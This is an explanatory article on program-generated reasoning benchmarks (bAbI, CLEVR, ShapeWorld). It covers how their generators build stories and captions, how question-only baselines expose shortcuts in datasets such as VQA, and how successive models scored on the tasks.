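# Generated Datasets for Testing Machine Reasoning: bAbI, ShapeWorld, CLEVR and Their Successors

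## What is a generated reasoning test, and why make one?

A generated reasoning test is a set of questions and answers that a computer program writes and researchers use to measure how well an artificial intelligence system reasons. The program makes up a small situation, such as people walking between rooms or colored blocks on a table, and describes it in sentences or draws it. It then adds a question and computes the answer from its own record of the situation. Three early examples are bAbI (2015), a set of very short stories with questions; CLEVR (2016), a set of questions about computer-drawn cubes, spheres and cylinders; and ShapeWorld (2017), which pairs pictures of flat colored shapes with true or false captions.

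A generated reasoning test is a kind of benchmark, a shared task with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A benchmark might have a thousand questions, scored by the percentage answered correctly. Most of the systems tested this way are machine learning models, which adjust their internal numbers to fit a large set of solved examples, the training data, rather than follow rules someone wrote for answering. Researchers then score the model on examples they held back, the test data. For example, a model might train on ten thousand stories with answers and then be tested on a thousand new ones.

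Suppose a program keeps track of where Anna is and what she is holding. It has her pick up a lamp in the kitchen, moves her to the garden, and prints "Anna picked up the lamp. Anna went to the garden. Where is the lamp?" along with the answer, "garden". This program is a *generator*, and the story, question and answer together make one *instance*. The program's internal record (Anna is in the garden, Anna holds the lamp) is the *world state*. The generator takes the answer from that record, so it doesn't have to interpret its own sentences. The pattern "[person] went to the [place]" is a *template*, a sentence with slots that the generator fills.

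If a quirk in the program puts the lamp in the garden in nine stories out of ten, a model can score 90 percent by answering "garden" every time. This regularity is a *shortcut*, a way to get the right answer without the reasoning the test is meant to require. A researcher can find it by training a model on the questions without the stories. If this *partial-input baseline* also scores 90 percent, a high score on the test is weak evidence that a model can follow a story.

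New stories from the same program at the same settings form a *same-distribution test*. Stories with twice as many moves as any in the training data form a *shifted test*. Many shifted tests measure *compositional generalization*, the handling of new combinations of familiar parts. In *ShapeWorld* (Kuhnle and Copestake, 2017), for example, models train on other yellow shapes and on rectangles of other colors, but see yellow rectangles only in the test.

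### Right answers without the picture

Much of the case for generating tests comes from problems with questions people wrote about photographs. The best-known collection, the VQA (visual question answering) dataset, paired about 204,000 photographs with 614,000 such questions. Around 2016 researchers noticed how well a model could do on it without the photographs. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) reported that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41 percent of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39 percent of those beginning "How many". Always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" scored 87 percent, because people wrote the questions while looking at the photographs and rarely asked about things that weren't there.

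A model that received only the questions scored 48.21 percent. A model of nearly the same design that also received the photographs scored 54.40 percent, and the stronger model that won the 2016 VQA Challenge scored 60.36 percent. So the question-only model achieved most of the winner's score.

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, tested the same models in another way. They cut questions off partway and found that, for 40 to 49 percent of questions depending on the model, the answer after half the words was already the final one. They also asked the same question about many photographs. The simplest of their three models gave the same answer for at least half the photographs on 56 percent of the questions. When the challenge winner repeated one answer across slightly more than half the photographs, it was right 73 percent of the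 time, against 60 percent overall. For example, people asked "What covers the ground?" when the ground was covered in snow, so "snow" was always a good answer. They remarked that this behavior is in a sense correct, since training pushes a model to match the statistics of its data.

Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, compared the situation to that of Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic. Careful observation showed that Hans was reacting to cues from the people watching him. His owner gave these cues without knowing it, and ordinary spectators did not notice them. The comparison fits because nobody had set out to cheat, the answers were right, and only a change in the conditions could reveal what produced them. Johnson and colleagues named CLEVR, pronounced "clever", after the horse.

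To try to repair the photograph questions, Goyal and colleagues showed workers a question, its photograph and 24 similar photographs, and had them pick one for which the same question has a different answer. A model that receives only the question must then get at least one of the pair wrong. The answers have to be balanced for each question, not only over the whole dataset. "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98 percent of the time and "Is the man standing" had the answer "no" 69 percent of the time, and both patterns can survive in a dataset that is half "yes" and half "no".

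On the paired photographs, the challenge winner's accuracy fell from 60.36 to 54.22 percent. But the repair was laborious and incomplete. For 22 percent of the questions the workers found no suitable photograph (a banana that isn't yellow, for example, is hard to find), and in about 9 percent of cases the second photograph had the same answer as the first.

The problem has persisted since 2016. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran four leading models on six widely used image and video benchmarks with the visual input removed, and on average the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy. Some of that is luck, because the ratio includes answers a model would get right by picking at random. Luck is a less likely explanation for their other experiment, in which they trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays.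 On held-out questions it beat human radiologists and every leading image model they compared it with. Models also did markedly worse when told to guess than when the prompt simply left the image out, so a partial-input baseline can understate the problem if the prompt is poorly worded.

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (*MMGist*, 2026) audited 18 current benchmarks and removed 9,465 of 23,250 questions (40.7 percent) because models answered them too well from the text alone. On AI2D, a diagram benchmark, text-only accuracy was 66.7 percent.

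A test can mostly prevent models from answering without the image, even if it isn't made by a generator. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of 522 visual reasoning tasks, a model scored 53.6 percent with the images and 6.6 percent without them. Without the images, it passed only four tasks on all three attempts. A generator lets test makers set the balance of answers by rule.

### Wrong answers that explain nothing

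Shortcuts make right answers hard to interpret, and wrong answers on the same benchmarks are hard to interpret too. If a model gives the wrong color for the cup to the left of the laptop, it may have failed to recognize the cup, mixed up left and right, or never learned the word "laptop". Johnson and colleagues complained that many methods for answering questions about photographs barely beat simple baselines and that nobody could tell which of these failures was responsible.

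Weston, Bordes and colleagues had already made the same complaint about text in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015), which introduced bAbI. MCTest, a reading test of the time, had 660 stories with questions. A single question could require working out whom a pronoun referred to, making a deduction and applying common sense, so a wrong answer did not show which step had gone wrong.

### What a generator offers

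The generator computes each answer from the world state, so nobody has to collect or check labels. With human-made questions, this takes considerable work. Yuan and colleagues found 695 questions that none of twelve models ever got right, and manual checking traced 27.8 percent of them to defects in the questions or their scoring. But a generator's answers are correct only by its own definitions. The meaning of "behind" in English depends on viewpoint and context, so Johnson and colleagues had to replace it with a geometric rule about positions on the ground.

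Weston and colleagues modeled bAbI on software testing, where a programmer checks each small function separately before testing them together. Each task is meant to test one skill. One requires a single fact from the story, another requires chaining two facts together, and another requires counting. The hope is that a system that passes the one-fact task but fails the two-fact task has a problem with chaining. The skills are not perfectly separated, even by design. The negation task, for instance, presupposes the ability to answer yes-or-no questions.

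A generator gives researchers control over the balance of answers. It can produce many candidate questions and discard some until the answers are roughly even within each kind of question, a procedure called rejection sampling. CLEVR has eight colors, and a model given only the questions got the color right about 12.5 percent of the time, which is chance. A generator can also ask the same question about two scenes by making one change to the world state, while Goyal and colleagues needed a large annotation effort to do this.

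Balance also covers what the questions are about. Kuhnle and Copestake (2017), in *Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing*, pointed out that photographs over-represent what people like to photograph (the animals in VQA are mostly cats and dogs) and that workers paid per caption write short, simple ones. Generated data has neither bias unless the generator's author builds it in. For example, ShapeWorld can produce "More than one of the seven cyan shapes is a cyan square", a caption few paid workers would write.

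**Unlimited examples.** A model that passes over a fixed dataset many times may memorize it. Kuhnle and Copestake treat a dataset as a process that can supply a new example at every step of training. This also lets researchers measure how many examples a model needs to learn a skill, which Weston and colleagues thought worth reporting. When the research question changes, researchers can change a setting in the generator, whereas balancing VQA took another round of human labor.

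With a generator, researchers can make the test data differ from the training data in a known way. They usually split one pool of data at random into training and test parts, so a shortcut that works in one part also works in the other, and the test score cannot reveal it. In one of the ShapeWorld datasets, models train on pictures with one, two, three or five objects and are tested on pictures with six. A model can be perfect during training and fail completely on the test, and because the experimenter chose the difference, the failure has few possible causes.

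### XOR, toy blocks and the road to bAbI

Artificial data is much older than these datasets. Weston and colleagues trace its use in machine learning back to XOR, a problem with two inputs, each 0 or 1, where the correct output is 1 exactly when the inputs differ. Although the problem has only four cases, a network with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot solve it, because no straight line separates the two cases with output 1 from the two with output 0. This limitation helped motivate networks with more layers.

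Weston and colleagues also saw synthetic problems as one way for a field to avoid getting stuck on simple methods, which large amounts of real data tend to favor. For example, counting which words tend to follow which works well as a model of language but is nowhere near understanding it.

The miniature world comes from another line of work. Between 1968 and 1970 Terry Winograd, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote SHRDLU, a program that held typed conversations in English about a simulated robot arm and some toy blocks on a table. His premise, set out in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971), was that a computer cannot deal sensibly with language unless it understands the subject. Nobody could give a program everything a person knows, so he chose what *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) calls "picking a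 tiny bit of the world to talk about".

SHRDLU kept a list of facts about its blocks, such as their colors and which ones supported others. This list is a world state in the sense used here. SHRDLU used it to produce its own replies. For example, when told to grasp "the pyramid" in a scene with three, it replied that it did not understand which pyramid the user meant. In a generated test, the generator keeps the list, and the model under test receives only the sentences or the picture.

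Winograd warned that a program may succeed in a small world because its author has chosen a problem that some special-purpose trick can solve. His example was ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist largely by rearranging the user's own sentences. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later objected that combining small worlds, however many, does not produce the everyday world.

The first sets of generated questions about pictures were small. DAQUAR included 420 synthetic questions made from eight templates, and SHAPES had 15,616 questions, of which only 244 were distinct. CLEVR had more than 853,000 distinct questions.

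### A complement to real data

The papers that introduced bAbI, CLEVR and ShapeWorld do not offer their data as a replacement for tests on real text and photographs. Weston and colleagues wrote that the bAbI tasks "are not a substitute for real data, but should complement them". Johnson and colleagues warned that accuracy on CLEVR "is not an end goal in itself", because a programmer who knows the rules of the CLEVR world could write a system by hand that does well on it and is useless on an ordinary photograph. They wanted researchers to use CLEVR alongside other datasets.

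Kuhnle and Copestake called artificial data a necessary but not sufficient benchmark for genuine language understanding. If they are right, failing such a test is evidence against a model's understanding, but passing it doesn't establish that the model understands. They accepted that success on narrow datasets might not carry over directly to broad ones like VQA, but argued that the underlying mechanisms are important in the longer run.

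## How does bAbI generate its stories and questions?

The stories in bAbI come from a simulator that works like a text adventure game, in which a player types commands such as "get lamp" and the program works out what changes. Weston and colleagues at Facebook AI Research wrote the simulator to choose the commands itself, carry them out, and turn them into English sentences and questions.

### The simulator

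The program stores a state for each person, object and place in the simulated world. A person has a location, perhaps some possessions, and a condition such as hunger. An object has a size, a color and a marker for whether it is edible, and some objects, such as boxes and tables, can hold others. For each place, the program stores which other places connect to it and in which direction.

There are ten commands. People can go to a place, get an object, get an object from inside another, put an object in or on another, give an object to someone, and drop an object. A "set" command changes a state directly, for example by making John hungry. The other three, "look", "inventory" and "examine", are familiar from adventure games, where players use them to inspect things.

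The program checks that a command makes sense before carrying it out. Characters can't get an object that someone already has, drop one they don't have, or go to a place that doesn't connect to where they are. They can also have rules, such as looking for food when hungry. Without a rule, the program picks valid commands at random, so many bAbI stories consist of characters wandering between rooms and picking things up.

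Each task uses only the commands it needs. Questions about a person's location need only "go", while questions about an object's location also need "get" and "drop". Weston and colleagues illustrate the object questions with the commands "joe go playground; bob go office; joe get football". The table traces these commands through the program and gives one possible wording for each.

| Command | Change in the world state | Sentence in the story |
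|---|---|---|
| joe go playground | Joe's location is now the playground | Joe went to the playground. |
| bob go office | Bob's location is now the office | Bob travelled to the office. |
| joe get football | Joe now has the football | Joe picked up the football. |

The program can now generate the question "where football?", which becomes "Where is the football?" in the finished story. No sentence gives the football's location, but in the world state Joe has the football and is in the playground, so the answer is "playground". If the next command were "joe go kitchen", the answer would change to "kitchen", although the new sentence wouldn't mention the football. The command "bob get football" could not come next, because Joe has the football.

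A small grammar supplies the wording. It gives each verb several synonyms, so "get" can appear as "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took", and "drop" as "dropped", "left", "discarded" or "put down". In the tasks about pronouns, it can also replace a name with "he", which always refers to the nearest person mentioned. It can add phrases such as "this evening" in the task about time.

The world state contains facts that the story leaves out. If Joe picked up the football before any sentence had given his location, the program could locate the football but a reader could not. The public version of the generator, a rewrite of the original program, keeps a separate record of what a reader could know after each sentence and which sentence supplied each fact. Each question therefore comes with the numbers of its *supporting facts*, the sentences a reader needs to answer it. In the football story,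 these are the first and third sentences.

A task typically has 4 people, 6 places and 3 objects, and the whole dataset uses about 150 different words. Sentences are short and rarely contain one clause inside another.

Weston and colleagues pointed out that the stories look much harder to a machine that knows no English. They showed this by consistently replacing each letter with another, so that "John is in the playground" became "Sbdm ip im vdu yonrckblms". This version is equivalent to the original for a model that learns only from bAbI, but not for a present-day language model, which has already learned from other text what "picked up" means.

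### Twenty small tests

The simulator produces twenty tasks. Each answer is one word or a short list of words, so scoring is simply right or wrong, and an adult without special training could get every question right. Here are six of the tasks, with shortened examples:

| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three supporting facts | John picks up the apple, goes to the office, goes to the kitchen and drops it. Where was the apple before the kitchen? | office |
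| Counting | Daniel picks up a football and drops it, then takes the milk and an apple. How many objects does he have? | two |
| Basic deduction | Sheep are afraid of wolves. Gertrude is a sheep. What is Gertrude afraid of? | wolves |
| Basic induction | Lily is a swan and she is white. Greg is a swan. What color is Greg? | white |
| Positional reasoning | A triangle is right of a blue square, and a red square is on top of the blue one. Is the red square left of the triangle? | yes |
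| Path finding | The kitchen is north of the hallway and the den is east of it. How do you get from the den to the kitchen? | west, north |

Other tasks cover yes-or-no questions, negation, pronouns, lists, relative size and people's motives. One allows "maybe" as an answer, because a story may leave open whether John is in the classroom or the playground.

In the swan question, Greg could be a black swan, and Weston and colleagues acknowledged that an answer reached by induction may be false. Because they generated the stories with a simulator, they could decide how often such an answer would be wrong.

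### The first results

Weston and colleagues trained several kinds of model on 1,000 questions per task and tested them on another 1,000. The simplest was an N-gram model, which finds the story sentences that share a word with the question, collects short runs of words from them, and learns which answers tend to go with those runs. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads the text in order and keeps a running internal summary.

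A Memory Network, a design that some of the same researchers introduced in 2014, stores each sentence separately. Given a question, it finds the stored sentence that best matches it, then another that best matches the question and the first sentence together, and uses all three to pick an answer word. Weston and colleagues also built several extensions of it. The figures below are percentages of correct answers from an early 2015 version of the paper.

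| Task | N-grams | LSTM | Memory Network | Best extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three supporting facts | 7 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Two-argument relations | 50 | 61 | 71 | 100 |
| Yes/no questions | 49 | 48 | 47 | 100 |
| Counting | 52 | 49 | 68 | 85 |
| Positional reasoning | 46 | 51 | 54 | 65 |
| Path finding | 0 | 8 | 0 | 36 |
| Mean of all 20 tasks | 34 | 49 | 75 | 93 |

The comparison favors the Memory Networks because they received the supporting facts for each question during training, while the LSTM received only the answers. Weston and colleagues acknowledged this and described the extra help as far more than a realistic setting would provide.

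The separate tasks helped the researchers find faults in the Memory Network. The original version always retrieved two sentences, so it scored 20 percent on questions that need three. When the researchers let it continue until it selected a special "stop" entry, it scored 100 percent. The original also ignored word order, so it could not distinguish "the office is north of the bedroom" from "the bedroom is north of the office". Adding short runs of words to its representation of each sentence fixed that.

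The network unexpectedly failed on yes-or-no questions. Whether "yes" is correct depends on how the question and the supporting fact match, and the network's scoring function could not represent this three-way relation. The problem is similar to XOR, and adding a nonlinear step raised the score from 47 to 100 percent.

Weston and colleagues counted a task as failed if accuracy was below 95 percent, a threshold they called arbitrary. The best extension of Memory Networks failed four tasks: counting, lists, positional reasoning and path finding. With more training questions it passed lists (at 5,000) and counting (at 10,000). It still failed positional reasoning and path finding at 10,000, and the researchers suspected that these tasks need a general search procedure, which Memory Networks lack.

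bAbI's creators wrote that a learner that solves the tasks "is not necessarily close to solving AI", but that one that fails any of them is definitely not going to solve it. The first claim has held up well, but the second is too strong even on their own evidence, because the same network failed counting with 1,000 training questions and passed with 10,000. A failure therefore counts against a model with a particular amount and kind of training. It can also be undeserved, since a few bAbI questions have wrong recorded answers.

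### How later systems solved the tasks

Within a year, Lee, He and colleagues (2015) had solved nearly all of bAbI without learning from its answers. In *Reasoning in Vector Space*, they wrote the reasoning rules by hand. Their program parses every sentence correctly because bAbI's vocabulary is tiny and its grammar is unambiguous. It then stores the facts as matrices, or grids of numbers, and multiplies them to answer questions.

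In the football story, let f, j and p be lists of numbers (vectors of length 1) for the football, Joe and the playground. "Joe has the football" becomes the matrix fjᵀ, and "Joe is in the playground" becomes jpᵀ. Multiplying them gives

(fjᵀ)(jpᵀ) = f(jᵀj)pᵀ = fpᵀ

because jᵀj equals 1 for a vector of length 1. The result, fpᵀ, is the matrix for "the football is in the playground". So one multiplication makes the inference that the question requires.

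This program answered every test question correctly on 18 of the 20 tasks, and scored 99.8 percent on three-argument relations (who gave what to whom) and 99.5 percent on basic induction. Lee and colleagues found that the same kind of chaining was enough for all the tasks except positional reasoning and path finding, which need independent relations such as north-south and east-west. Because so many of the tasks share one pattern, they warned that judging a network's abilities by bAbI alone could be dangerous. A network that learns to follow "belongs to" from one fact to the next has most of what it needs for tasks with different names, such as deduction and supporting facts.

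In *Reading Comprehension using Entity-based Memory Networks*, Wang, Sudoh and colleagues (2016) argued more bluntly that anyone who reverse-engineers the generator's entities and rules can easily reach 100 percent, and that neural networks may do well partly because they infer those rules from the text. The rules of a world with six rooms may be of little use outside it, though a learning system should infer rules from examples. Their own network, which stores information about people and things instead of whole sentences, still scored only 53 percent on path finding and 67 percent on positional reasoning.

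*Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Recurrent Entity Network, the first neural network to pass all twenty tasks. It has a fixed number of memory slots and updates them after every sentence, before it receives the question. After "Mary picked up the ball", for example, it can update a slot for Mary and a slot for the ball. When Mary later goes to the garden, the ball's slot can change too, because it already contains information about Mary.

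With 10,000 training questions per task, the network's average error was 0.5 percent. Henaff and colleagues compared it with earlier networks, counting any task with more than 5 percent error as failed. The Neural Turing Machine, an early network with a memory it could write to, failed 16 tasks, and its successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer, failed two. Most of the earlier models got about half of the basic induction questions wrong.

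They also looked inside a simplified version of the network after it had read a story whose question was where the milk was. The slots held the right final location for the milk, the football and all four people. This is better evidence than the score that the network tracks the world, since a shortcut to the milk's location wouldn't require the other locations. The slots for rooms held nothing useful, probably because this task never has questions such as "Who is in the kitchen?"

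However, "solved" here depends on generous conditions. For each task, Henaff and colleagues trained the network ten times and kept the run that did best on a separate set of validation questions. When they trained one network on all the tasks together, even the best run got 52 percent of the induction questions wrong. With 1,000 training questions per task, the number Weston and colleagues had used, the network failed 15 of the 20 tasks. Henaff and colleagues called success with that many questions an open problem.

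### Answers from part of the input

The 2015 paper included no partial-input baselines. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) added them in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, training a later kind of memory network on scrambled data. For a passage-only model, they kept each story and its correct answer but attached a randomly chosen question. For a question-only model, they kept the question and answer but swapped the story.

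On the task with two supporting facts, the network scored 100 percent when given both the passage and the question, and 86 percent when given only the passage. Passage-only models scored above 50 percent on 14 of the 20 tasks, and reached 100 percent on the task about people's motives. On the size task ("Does the chocolate fit in the box?"), the network scored 93 percent with both the passage and the question, and 91 percent with only the question.

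Kaushik and Lipton don't explain how each shortcut arises, but sample stories suggest some explanations. In one story from the two-fact task, the only object anyone picks up is a football, and all three questions are "Where is the football?", so a model can predict the question and hardly needs to read it. The size task reuses the same few objects. If chocolate is nearly always smaller than a box, a model can answer from the question alone.

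On most of the tasks with a place as the answer, the question-only scores are between 15 and 18 percent, about what random guessing among six places would give, so the generator worked as intended there. On the task with three supporting facts, the network oddly scored higher without the real questions (60 percent) than with the full data (39 percent). Evidently it trained badly on that task, so the 39 percent is not a good measure of how hard the questions are.

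These baselines affect how to interpret a model's score. A model that scores 86 percent on the two-fact task may be ignoring the questions entirely, and only higher accuracy is evidence that it uses them. On the size task, the baseline is so close to 100 percent that even a perfect score would show little about whether a model can chain comparisons.

Kaushik and Lipton ran the same kind of test on SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions that paid workers wrote about passages of text. A strong model found the exact answer to 70.7 percent of questions when given both the passage and the question, 10.9 percent from the passage alone and 0.6 percent from the question alone. These questions depended on both parts of the input far more consistently than the generated ones did, though part of the difference comes from the format, since a SQuAD answer can be any stretch of the passage and lucky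 guesses are rare. Generated data can be balanced, but only if someone first checks for the imbalance.

### Work with bAbI since 2025

Researchers still use the bAbI tasks, though rarely as a general measure of progress in AI. In *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025), a large language model translates each sentence into a logical statement, such as go_to(mary, garden). A separate program then searches for general rules that explain the right answers in the training data. One rule might be that people start carrying an object when they get it and stop when they drop it. People can read the rules to check whether the system has found the intended reasoning.

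The system solved 15 tasks with 100 percent accuracy and no human help. It also solved the counting task after the researchers supplied a definition of counting, and with human help it reached 97.8 percent on positional reasoning. It could not solve the tasks with two or three supporting facts or the one about who gave what to whom, mainly because there were too many candidate rules to search.

In 2015, Memory Networks did well on supporting facts but could not find paths. This system had nearly the opposite results, solving path finding but getting stuck on supporting facts. The difficulty of a bAbI task therefore depends heavily on the method, and a difficulty ranking for one kind of system may not apply to another.

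In *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities*, Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter (2025) studied how to train a language model on a new skill, in this case the bAbI tasks, without damaging its other abilities. Their starting model, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 54.9 percent on bAbI, which left room to improve.

The original generator had too few people, places and objects to produce more than a few thousand different questions per task. Later researchers added new ones, which raised the number to a few million. They then compared training on fresh questions with training repeatedly on the original 1,000 per task, using the same total amount of text. The fresh questions gave much better results on a test whose people, places and objects had never appeared in training. The 2015 experiments had no such test, so their scores don't show whether models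 learned how objects move in general or only how these particular objects move.

Other researchers have built new tests from bAbI. Tamari's *What's my model inside of?* (2023) describes Dyna-bAbI, a more flexible generator for testing new combinations of bAbI's skills. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) includes scores on BABILong, which hides the first five bAbI tasks in irrelevant text.

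## How does ShapeWorld generate captions that are true or false?

ShapeWorld draws a picture of flat colored shapes and writes captions for it with a general-purpose grammar of English. The model under test receives the picture and a caption and must decide whether the caption is true. Weston and colleagues had written a small grammar just for bAbI, and its sentences are short and repetitive. Kuhnle and Copestake, at the University of Cambridge, wanted ShapeWorld to also write sentences such as "Most squares are green and there are some circles which are blue".

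### From a list of shapes to a sentence

The program starts with a list of objects, called the world state. For each object, it picks one of eight shapes (square, rectangle, triangle, pentagon, cross, circle, semicircle or ellipse), one of seven colors, and a position, size, rotation and shade. It then draws the world state as a 64 × 64 pixel picture and adds a little random noise.

Next the program picks a pattern for the caption. The pattern is a small graph of the sentence's meaning rather than a template, and it uses a notation called Dependency Minimal Recursion Semantics (DMRS). For example, the graph for "A square is red" has three nodes, "a", "square" and "red". One arrow links "a" to "square", and another links "red" to "square" to show that "red" describes the square.

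The English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules that linguists wrote by hand, then turns the graph into a sentence. It covers about 80 percent of the sentences in Wikipedia, so ShapeWorld's captions use only a small part of it. The grammar fills in details that the graph leaves open, such as whether to use "is" or "are" and singular or plural, and it can rephrase "blue circles" as "circles which are blue". Someone writing templates has to handle such details separately in every pattern, and even choosing between "a" and "an" can cause trouble.

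Small graphs can also be combined into larger ones. The graph for "There is a blue circle" is part of the graph for the longer caption about squares and circles. Kuhnle and Copestake therefore had to define "square", "green", "most" and "and" only once each, and the meaning of any caption that combines them follows from those definitions. Kuhnle's doctoral thesis on ShapeWorld, *Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds* (2020), describes producing simple captions in Chinese by swapping in a Chinese grammar and a new word list.

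A good grammar doesn't guarantee natural English, though. One of the later datasets includes captions such as "More than no shape is a square".

### Working out whether a caption is true

Each word in a caption corresponds to an operation on the list of objects. "Square" keeps only the squares, "green" keeps only the green objects, and "most" compares the sizes of two sets. The caption "Most squares are green and there are some circles which are blue" is true if

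(number of green squares) / (number of squares) > 1/2, and there is at least one blue circle.

Suppose a picture has five squares (three green, one red and one white), two circles (one blue and one yellow) and a blue triangle.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Count the squares | 5 |
| Count the green squares | 3 |
| Check "most" | 3/5 = 0.6, which is more than 1/2, so true |
| Count the blue circles | 1 |
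| Check "some" | at least 1, so true |
| Combine with "and" | both parts are true, so the caption is true |

If one of the green squares were red, the fraction would be 2/5 and the caption would be false. It would also be false if two of four squares were green, because the caption requires more than half. Many English speakers would expect "some circles" to mean at least two, but one is enough under the formula.

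A later version of the program deals with some of these borderline cases by adding a third value, "ambiguous", and discarding any caption that gets it. For example, one object counts as left of another only if they are farther apart horizontally than vertically. "Bigger" applies only to two objects of the same shape, because people may misjudge the relative sizes of different shapes, such as a triangle and a circle.

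### Making false captions

The 2017 program makes false captions in two ways. One is to write a true caption for one scene and show it with another. In Kuhnle and Copestake's example, the program writes "There is a red triangle" for a scene that contains one, then draws a different scene with a green triangle, a blue circle, a red cross, a red square and a green circle. The second scene contains a triangle and red shapes, so a model that looks for the two words separately will get the answer wrong. The other way is to change the caption. Either way, the program checks the caption against the picture to make sure it isn't true by accident.

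The version in Kuhnle's thesis usually makes a false caption by changing one detail of a true one, so that both are equally plausible. It chooses most of a caption's form before using the scene. If it chose the number to fit the scene, small numbers would tend to appear with specific descriptions ("one red square") and large numbers with vague ones ("four shapes"), and a model could learn those patterns instead of using the picture. The program also rejects captions that are true of any picture, such as "A square is a square".

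### Four datasets and what they hold back

Kuhnle and Copestake made four datasets, and in each one the test differs from the training data in a way they chose.

| Dataset | Example caption | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| OneShape | There is a blue rectangle. | Three shape-color pairs |
| MultiShape | There is a cyan shape. | The same three pairs, and six objects instead of one, two, three or five |
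| Spatial | A white circle is above a pentagon. | The same three pairs |
| Quantification | Most shapes are rectangles. | Eight objects instead of three, four, five or seven |

Eight shapes and seven colors make 56 pairs, and training uses 50 of them. The test adds yellow rectangles, cyan ellipses and magenta crosses. The other three pairs (red squares, green triangles and blue circles) appear in a validation set, which the researchers used to follow progress during training.

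### What the first models learned

Each model trained on 640,000 instances, with no repeats. One model received only the captions. A simple model processed the picture and the caption separately and multiplied the results. Two versions of a more elaborate design, hierarchical co-attention, matched parts of the picture with words, phrases and the whole sentence. The figures below are percentages of correct answers in training and then in testing. Guessing would score about 50.

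| Dataset | Caption only | Simple combination | Co-attention (parallel) | Co-attention (alternating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneShape | 51 / 50 | 81 / 66 | 90 / 78 | 92 / 77 |
| MultiShape | 62 / 67 | 72 / 72 | 72 / 69 | 71 / 68 |
| Spatial | 52 / 50 | 57 / 54 | 63 / 64 | 54 / 55 |
| Quantification | 57 / 56 | 56 / 58 | 76 / 78 | 74 / 78 |

On single shapes, the alternating model's score fell from 92 percent in training to 77 percent in testing, so it generalized only partly to the new pairs. On MultiShape, the caption-only model scored 67 percent in testing and the models that also received the picture scored at most 72 percent, so most of their performance there was possible without the picture.

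The best result on spatial relations was 65 percent, on the validation set. (The paper's text gives 60 percent, but its table of results has the higher figure.) Because a generator can produce a test set of just one kind of caption, Kuhnle and Copestake could examine the errors more closely. The parallel model rejected about 70 percent of the false captions in which the program had changed a shape or color, but only 30 percent of those with a reversed direction, such as "left" swapped with "right". This is what one would expect from a model that checks whether the objects are present but ignores their positions.

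The simple combined model answered "false" to almost every caption that used only the general word "shape", accepting just 4 percent of the true ones. Its rejection of 98 percent of the captions with reversed directions is therefore weak evidence that it could tell directions apart.

The quantifier results are harder to interpret. On test sets with a single quantifier, the parallel model scored 51 percent on "no", 51 on "all", 60 on "most" and 62 on "two". Kuhnle and Copestake suggested that the models had learned rough estimates of number instead of exact meanings. However, the parallel model scored 78 percent on the mixed test, higher than on any of the six single-quantifier sets reported. This would be impossible if the mixed test were made up of those six sets, so they probably differ from it in some other way. The near-chance scores are therefore weak evidence about any particular word.

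A network trained only to name an object's shape and color was right about 98 percent of the time, so poor recognition of shapes and colors did not cause these results.

### A rule the generator taught by accident

For the thesis, Kuhnle trained five newer models, which combine pictures and captions, on a wider range of datasets with 500,000 training instances each. Four of the five reached about 97 percent on simple captions like "There is a red square", but none got above 74 percent on captions that join two statements with a word like "or".

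On captions that mentioned a shape-color pair held back from training, every model scored between 28 and 30 percent, far worse than guessing. Kuhnle interpreted this as overfitting to the pairs the models had seen. But another result in the thesis suggests that the generator was partly responsible. It never drew a red square, one of the held-out pairs, in training, but it could still write "red square" in false captions, so every training caption that mentioned a red square was false. The caption-only model learned to reject such captions, which was always correct on the simple captions in the validation set. A model that learned the same rule would reject true captions about red squares in the test. The low scores therefore reflect this rule as well as any inability to combine "red" with "square".

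### Trouble with relations

Several of the later experiments concern FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation), a model that Perez and colleagues published in 2018. It processes a picture in layers, and the question or caption determines how much each layer strengthens or weakens particular visual features. FiLM correctly answered almost all of CLEVR's questions about computer-drawn solids.

Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake (2018), in *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?*, trained the FiLM model on ShapeWorld. It learned captions about existence, numbers and quantifiers almost perfectly, but hardly improved when trained only on captions that compare objects, such as "A red cross is to the left of a yellow shape". With only two objects in each picture, its accuracy reached about 85 percent.

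They then mixed the easy two-object pictures into the harder training data, and FiLM reached about 95 percent accuracy, but only when the proportion was right. When the easy pictures made up 45 or 60 percent of the data, FiLM did no better than chance. Training on the easy pictures first and the harder ones afterward was more reliable, and also led to about 95 percent. A researcher who tried only one mixture could have concluded that FiLM can't learn relations, or that it has no trouble with them.

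In *What is needed for simple spatial language capabilities in VQA?*, Kuhnle and Copestake (2019) looked for the parts of a model that help with words like "left" and "above". Of the five models they compared, FiLM did best on captions like "A square is to the left of a circle", scoring 77 percent. A relation network, which compares every pair of positions in the picture, scored 74 percent. The simplest model was a basic combination of picture and caption, and the other two did little better.

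Both leading models also received a map of coordinates that gave the location of each part of the picture. When the researchers removed the map, the relation network's accuracy dropped sharply. When they added it to another model that lacked the relation network's pairwise comparison, that model did as well as the relation network. So the coordinates improved accuracy here, while the pairwise comparison, which was designed for reasoning about relations, made no difference.

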